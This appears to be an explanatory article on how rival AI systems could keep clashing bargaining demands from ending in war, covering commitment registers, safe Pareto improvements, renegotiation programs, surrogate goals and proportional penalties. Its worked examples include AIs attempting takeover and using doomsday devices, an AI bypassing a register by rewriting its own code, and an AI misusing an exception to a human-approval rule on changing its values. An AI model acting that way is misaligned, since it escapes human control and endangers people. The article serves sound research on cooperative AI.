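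Besides choosing sensible demands, an AI would need to recognise ways to limit the damage if they clashed with a rival's. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on one class of these, safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. The group reports, on evidence it calls anecdotal, that current models mostly reason poorly about the idea even when given a lot of background, although they can help with some conceptual tasks.

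It plans to test models more systematically for cases where they endorse commitments or lines of reasoning that would rule out such improvements later. It thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones. It is also cautious about training models to avoid these failures, because a model that learned to be wary of commitments in general might put off the ones that would make conflict less damaging.

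## Ways to keep clashing demands from ending in war

Rivals can try to prevent a war over incompatible demands either before committing to them or when the demands clash. They can also arrange in advance for the conflict to do less damage. Most of these proposals rely on binding promises, and therefore on the same ability to commit that causes the problem.

### Time to take a demand back

A proposal called Boomerang would put a delay between announcing a commitment and being held to it. In the game of Chicken, this would be like a driver throwing his steering wheel out of the window and having it fly back once, so that he could catch it or let it go.

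All parties would register their commitments in one place, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, under these rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding after a fixed period, which nobody can shorten. Until then, whoever made it can revoke it.
2. Before the period ends, each party submits its final decision to keep or revoke the commitment, in a scrambled form that nobody can read. It reveals the decision afterwards, and the register checks that the two match.
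3. A party may make its decision depend on a rival's only if its own commitment becomes binding later than the rival's.

Suppose Alice registers a claim to 60% of a resource at noon, and Bob, who hasn't heard about it, claims 60% for himself a minute later. If claims became binding immediately, both would be stuck. If claims become binding a day after they are registered, Alice and Bob have time to notice the clash. Alice's claim becomes binding first, so she must simply decide whether to keep it. Bob can submit the decision "I revoke my claim if Alice keeps hers". He then gets 40% if she keeps her claim and 60% if she drops it.

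Bob could instead decide to keep his claim whatever happens. That would also get him 60% if Alice drops hers, but it would mean war if she doesn't. Because she can't see his decision before making her own, it can't scare her into dropping her claim, so he gains nothing by it. Alice can work this out and keep her claim.

The argument depends on secrecy. If Bob could prove in advance that he would never back down, Alice would have a reason to give way, so both would race to prove it first. Boomerang therefore lets anyone who learns a party's decision early cancel that party's commitment. Bob could still get around this by announcing his decision and paying a trusted agent to scramble and submit it for him. Alice might well believe him, but she couldn't prove that she knew what the agent had submitted.

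The protocol also leaves the parties racing to register first, because nothing in the rules limits the size of the first claim. If Alice expects Bob to give way, she may as well claim 90%, since Bob would still do better with 10% than with a war worth nothing. Claiming this much is a familiar way to exploit a rival who lowers its demand at a clash, but here only the first to register can do it. The protocol could therefore prevent a war while making it far more valuable to be first.

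Someone who expects to lose that race may prefer to commit outside the register. The protocol's designer considers this the hardest part of the plan, because committing through the register has to be easier or more convincing than committing outside it. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code can always bypass the register. The other participants could agree to punish outside commitments, but each would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

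### Sharing before anyone knows who will be strong

Rivals could also divide the resource before either has a reason to bind itself. In Forethought's example, the United States and China would both much prefer a guaranteed half of future resources to an even chance of dominating the other. The room for such a deal shrinks as they learn who is likely to win. Under Forethought's assumptions, the smallest shares they would accept are:

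| Stronger state's chance of dominating | Smallest share it would accept | Smallest share the weaker state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% |

Once the stronger state's chance of winning passes about 92%, it will no longer accept an even split, and when it is certain of winning, it has no selfish reason to share. Early talks also help because an equal split is an obvious compromise while the odds are even. Later, each state can use its own estimate of its chances to justify a larger claim.

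The objection to such deals is that the parties would agree to them before understanding what they were giving up. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A state might likewise regret a sharing agreement because it had reasoned poorly, and not merely because it would have won the gamble. Kokotajlo has much the same worry about early commitments. A sharing agreement is one too, but the parties make it jointly, so they at least avoid committing to incompatible demands.

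An agreement could cover only the resources that the parties expect to use in the next 20 years or so, and leave the rest for later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But whichever state is stronger when a deal expires will get better terms in the next one. If both foresee this, they may race to become stronger, and the deal may collapse before it expires. The parties could also let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judges that they were unwise to make it, though a state that was losing from the deal would then have a strong reason to influence the model.

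The two states would also need a way to enforce the deal. Forethought suggests that they could jointly build a military force, controlled by AI systems, that is strong enough to deter either state from breaking the deal. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing anyone could capture, but Forethought hopes that AI systems could be made resistant to tampering. It considers sharing agreements between major powers the most promising kind of early deal, but also the hardest to achieve.

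### Keeping the demands and changing the war

If both sides have already settled on demands that clash, they can still agree to fight in a less destructive way. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements in 2022. Suppose the parties would originally have used bargaining programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a proposed change turns these into *f*₁(*p*₁) and *f*₂(*p*₂). If *U*ᵢ is the payoff to party *i*, the change is a safe Pareto improvement when

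*U*ᵢ(*f*₁(*p*₁), *f*₂(*p*₂)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂)

for both parties and for every pair of original programs, and at least one party does strictly better in at least one case. Because the condition covers every pair, the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, or on how they would otherwise have bargained.

In a simple example, the two sides bargain exactly as they would have done, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour the result. A lottery that gives each side its real chance of winning would serve the same purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent. As with the lotteries discussed earlier, both sides must be able to bind themselves to the result.

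AI systems might arrange this through *renegotiation programs*. Such a program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If they would end in conflict, it proposes a less harmful outcome. If the other program proposes the same one, both carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their defaults.

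In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, agents A and B negotiate over which values to give a successor AI. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's default is to demand 50% of the influence over those values whatever happens. B's default is to demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

Now suppose both put these defaults inside renegotiation programs that propose "attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices". A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so bargaining fails as before and they still fight, but nobody triggers the device. Neither side has conceded any of its demand, and if either meets a rival without a renegotiation program, it behaves as it would have originally.

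*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explains why each side would want such a program even if it cares only about itself. The program acts as its default would have when the two proposals differ, so its owner loses nothing, and when they match, its owner does at least as well as before. The argument fails if the rival treats a willingness to renegotiate as a reason to bargain harder.

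### What each side can be sure of

Two rivals may both want a fallback but disagree about which one, which gives them a second bargaining problem. Suppose A would win a war 70% of the time. A may insist on a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of winning, while B insists on even odds. Both would prefer either lottery to war, but if neither accepts the other's, they fight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's. The second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If there is no meeting, both employers get nothing. Each assistant holds out for its own employer's favourite slot, so the meeting doesn't happen.

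An agreement is *efficient* if no alternative would help one party without hurting the other. The first two slots are efficient, and each employer's least preferred efficient agreement is worth 1. The third slot is also worth 1 to each employer, so the assistants can use it as a fallback.

Neither assistant weakens its position by accepting this fallback, because it gives the rival no more than giving in would. A coin toss between the first two slots would be better for both employers, worth an average of 2 to each. But if the second assistant expected a coin toss after every clash, it would have no reason to settle for 1, and the first would lose any chance of getting 3.

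Each assistant can list a set of acceptable fallback outcomes, so the two don't need to name the same one. They then use a rule fixed beforehand to choose an efficient outcome that is on both lists. After a clash that is worth nothing to either employer, the first assistant adds every outcome, including lotteries, that is worth exactly 1 to the second employer and at least 1 to its own. The second assistant does the same with the roles reversed. The two additions overlap only where each employer gets 1. An assistant can also make its list depend on the rival's program, so that it doesn't offer a modest fallback to a rival that would have accepted something better.

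DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, whatever program a player starts with, it expects to do at least as well after extending its list in this way. If both players do so, each gets at least the value of its least preferred efficient agreement. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The players choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- They know each other's payoffs.
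- Neither expects the other to respond to an extended list by bargaining harder.
- A player that is indifferent between a longer and a shorter list chooses the longer one.
- If the lists gain options that both players like at least as much as the current outcome, the rule for choosing doesn't make either of them worse off.

This guarantee protects only against wars that are worse for a state than giving up the whole resource, such as one that ends with a doomsday device. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the same result, describes two nations disputing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. The worst efficient agreement gives a nation none of the territory, which is still better than losing 50, so the guarantee rules out the war. But in the earlier example of two evenly matched states, war was worth 0.3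 of the resource to each. A state that gives up the whole resource gets 0, so a guarantee of at least 0 doesn't prevent that war. The two states may still find a fallback they both like, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

Even that protection can't be extended much without stronger assumptions. If each nation thinks the other will probably accept a one-sided fallback, each may propose the version that suits it best. In that case, neither has a reason to offer more than the guaranteed minimum.

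### Token games and outside bettors

Renegotiation programs require agents that can read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a way for rivals to improve on the outcome of a game by first playing a modified version of it themselves. Before this *token game*, the players promise to act in the real game according to whatever combination of moves comes up. Each player then writes down a move, and they reveal their moves together. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original but better results, the players should make the same choices in it as they would have in the original.

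Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this idea to a game of Chicken. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. In every outcome except the crash, the payoffs add up to 6, the highest total available, so neither driver could do better without the other doing worse. The drivers could agree to make the crash less painful, but not swerving would then be safer, which would change the game. Payments between the drivers can't solve this problem.

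Two drivers in a game of chicken can avoid a crash by making a bet with an outsider. They promise that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and then each pay the outsider 12. This lowers each driver's payoff from 3 to −9, so daring is as risky as before, but nobody crashes. The outsider pays for the bet in advance, and the drivers share the money whatever they write. In the game's balanced equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36. The outsider's chance of receiving 24 is therefore worth two-thirds, and each driver gains a third.

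The drivers have to sell the bet before making any other commitments. Otherwise, they might try to raise its price by making a damaging outcome more likely. They also need an outsider they can pay and a way to guarantee payment. Two powers that together control almost everything may have neither.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often safe Pareto improvements exist, using 350,000 games with random payoffs. Token games made an improvement possible in 9% of cases, rising to 46% when the players could also pay each other. But in about 71% of the games where payments made an improvement possible, only one player could gain from it. In the games where both could gain but wanted different improvements, the one that one player liked best gave the other, on average, 9% of the most it could have gained. Payments therefore create many more improvements but make it harder to agree on one. Random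 games may not resemble real disputes, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often rivals on the brink of war could find such an improvement.

### Higher demands once conflict is cheaper

A fallback makes a failed bargain less harmful, so it could backfire by tempting both sides to take more risks, as a milder war did in the earlier worked example. It works only if the parties bargain as though failure would still lead to the original war.

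The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same as it would if its rival refused to take part in the improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands the same as it would if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. Suppose an AI demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't expected its rival to accept a fallback. It meets the first version because it treats participants and others alike, but it fails the second. If its rival refuses the fallback, the extra 10% makes a real war more likely. The Center hasn't settled which version rivals would insist on.

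Either condition is hard to check, since a rival would have to know what the AI would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. In the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the rival can find out by reading the AI's code. The Center also thinks their main algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback even to a rival that renegotiates more aggressively, so the rival risks little by doing so. It thinks the offer could easily be made conditional, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

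A rival might also notice that an AI uses fallbacks, conclude that it is an easier target, and demand more from it without examining its program. The AI would then have been better off without the fallbacks.

### Surrogate goals

An agent that expects threats can give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new concern that the agent itself doesn't share. The agent hopes that others will threaten this concern instead of anything it values. For example, an AI might build a successor that hates to see anyone smash a certain kind of glass bead.

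The extortionist from earlier demands 10 and would spend 5 to carry out a threat. If smashing beads would cost it only 4.9, and the successor is exactly as likely to give in to either threat, the extortionist does slightly better by threatening the beads. When a threat fails, the extortionist smashes some beads and the AI loses nothing it originally cared about. The extortionist's incentives barely change, since the chance of success it needs to make a threat worthwhile falls only from 33.3% to 32.9%.

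Extortionists would go back to the old threats if the successor gave in less often to threats against beads, and new extortionists would appear if it gave in more often. The order of decisions also matters. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain will take threats to the beads seriously, but it may be reckless if it sets its demands first, knowing that only beads will be at risk.

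This approach suits threats better than demands made without threats. A rival that has claimed 60% of a valley wants the land, and offering it beads to smash won't make it withdraw its claim. Two rivals could tell their delegates to treat a harmless contest as war, but they would need to agree on the contest and accept its result, as with a simulated war.

### Commitments that rule the remedy out

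The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it worries that someone may rule out these improvements first. If an AI has bound itself to demand 60%, fight if refused and ignore all further proposals, it can't add a fallback that it thinks of later.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. In the Center's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have let the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot possibly reach a human. An AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might misuse this exception, but the Center thinks that risk would be minimal.

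Waiting may not be safe either. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties commit independently. The Center reports that, in unpublished work, the core of their argument seems to hold without this assumption, but the Center still needs to check this more carefully. If fallbacks are harder to arrange once one side has moved, an AI that delays all its commitments to be careful could miss its chance to arrange them.

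### Penalties that grow with the overlap

A fallback replaces the whole war. Rivals could also make the damage proportional to the size of their disagreement, using the softer rule that a commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sketched. Each side claims a share *d*. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond 1 − *d*, and then a further half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of *d*. If both claim the same share, each ends up with *s*, where

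*s* = (1 − *d*) − (*d* − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2 − 3*d*.

For two claims of 51%, this gives the 47% mentioned earlier. The total loss is always three times the overlap, so it is small for small disagreements and grows with larger ones. The table compares this rule with a milder version, in which each side destroys only 0.1% for every 1% of its own shortfall.

| Each side claims | Each keeps under the original rule | Each keeps under the milder rule |
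|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 49% |
| 55% | 35% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 38% |

Under the original rule, two claims of 60% leave each side with 20%, the same share they would have got from the war in the opening example. The milder rule saves much more of the resource, but it also makes greed less risky. Suppose one side is considering a claim of 60% instead of 50%, and its rival will either claim half or be compliant and accept whatever is left. If the rival is compliant, the larger claim gains 10 points. If the rival claims half, the larger claim loses 10 points under the original rule and about 1 point under the milder one. The larger claim is therefore the better choice on average when the chance of meeting a compliant rival is above 50% under the original rule, but only about 10% under the milder one.

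The scheme also needs a kind of damage that both sides can measure and control. Two companies could delete agreed amounts of computing time, but armies can't be relied on to destroy exactly 6% of a province. If one side follows the proportional rule while the other has committed to all-out war over any overlap, the first side's restraint may not protect either of them.

### Majority rule

Miettinen and Vanberg found that groups can avoid wasteful delay by giving up unanimity. Suppose three members are dividing a budget. A makes the proposal, B has committed to reject anything below 60%, and C has committed to reject anything below 50%. If all three must agree, no proposal can pass until a commitment lapses. If two votes are enough, A can offer C half, keep the other half and leave B with nothing. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to ask for less than C.

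When a group must decide unanimously, it avoids delay only in some equilibria, and these exist only when the group is small and commitments are likely to hold. Miettinen and Vanberg point to the World Trade Organization, which missed a deadline in December 2002 because a single member blocked consensus.

The model leaves out the harm a majority may do to members it outvotes, and it assumes those members accept the result. With only two rivals, each would keep a veto, and a third party could break the tie only if both had agreed to obey it or it was strong enough to make them.

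Majority rule might help prevent war among several AI systems if a majority could impose its decision on the rest. But a powerful system that expected to lose the vote could refuse to take part, or attack before the others had formed a coalition.
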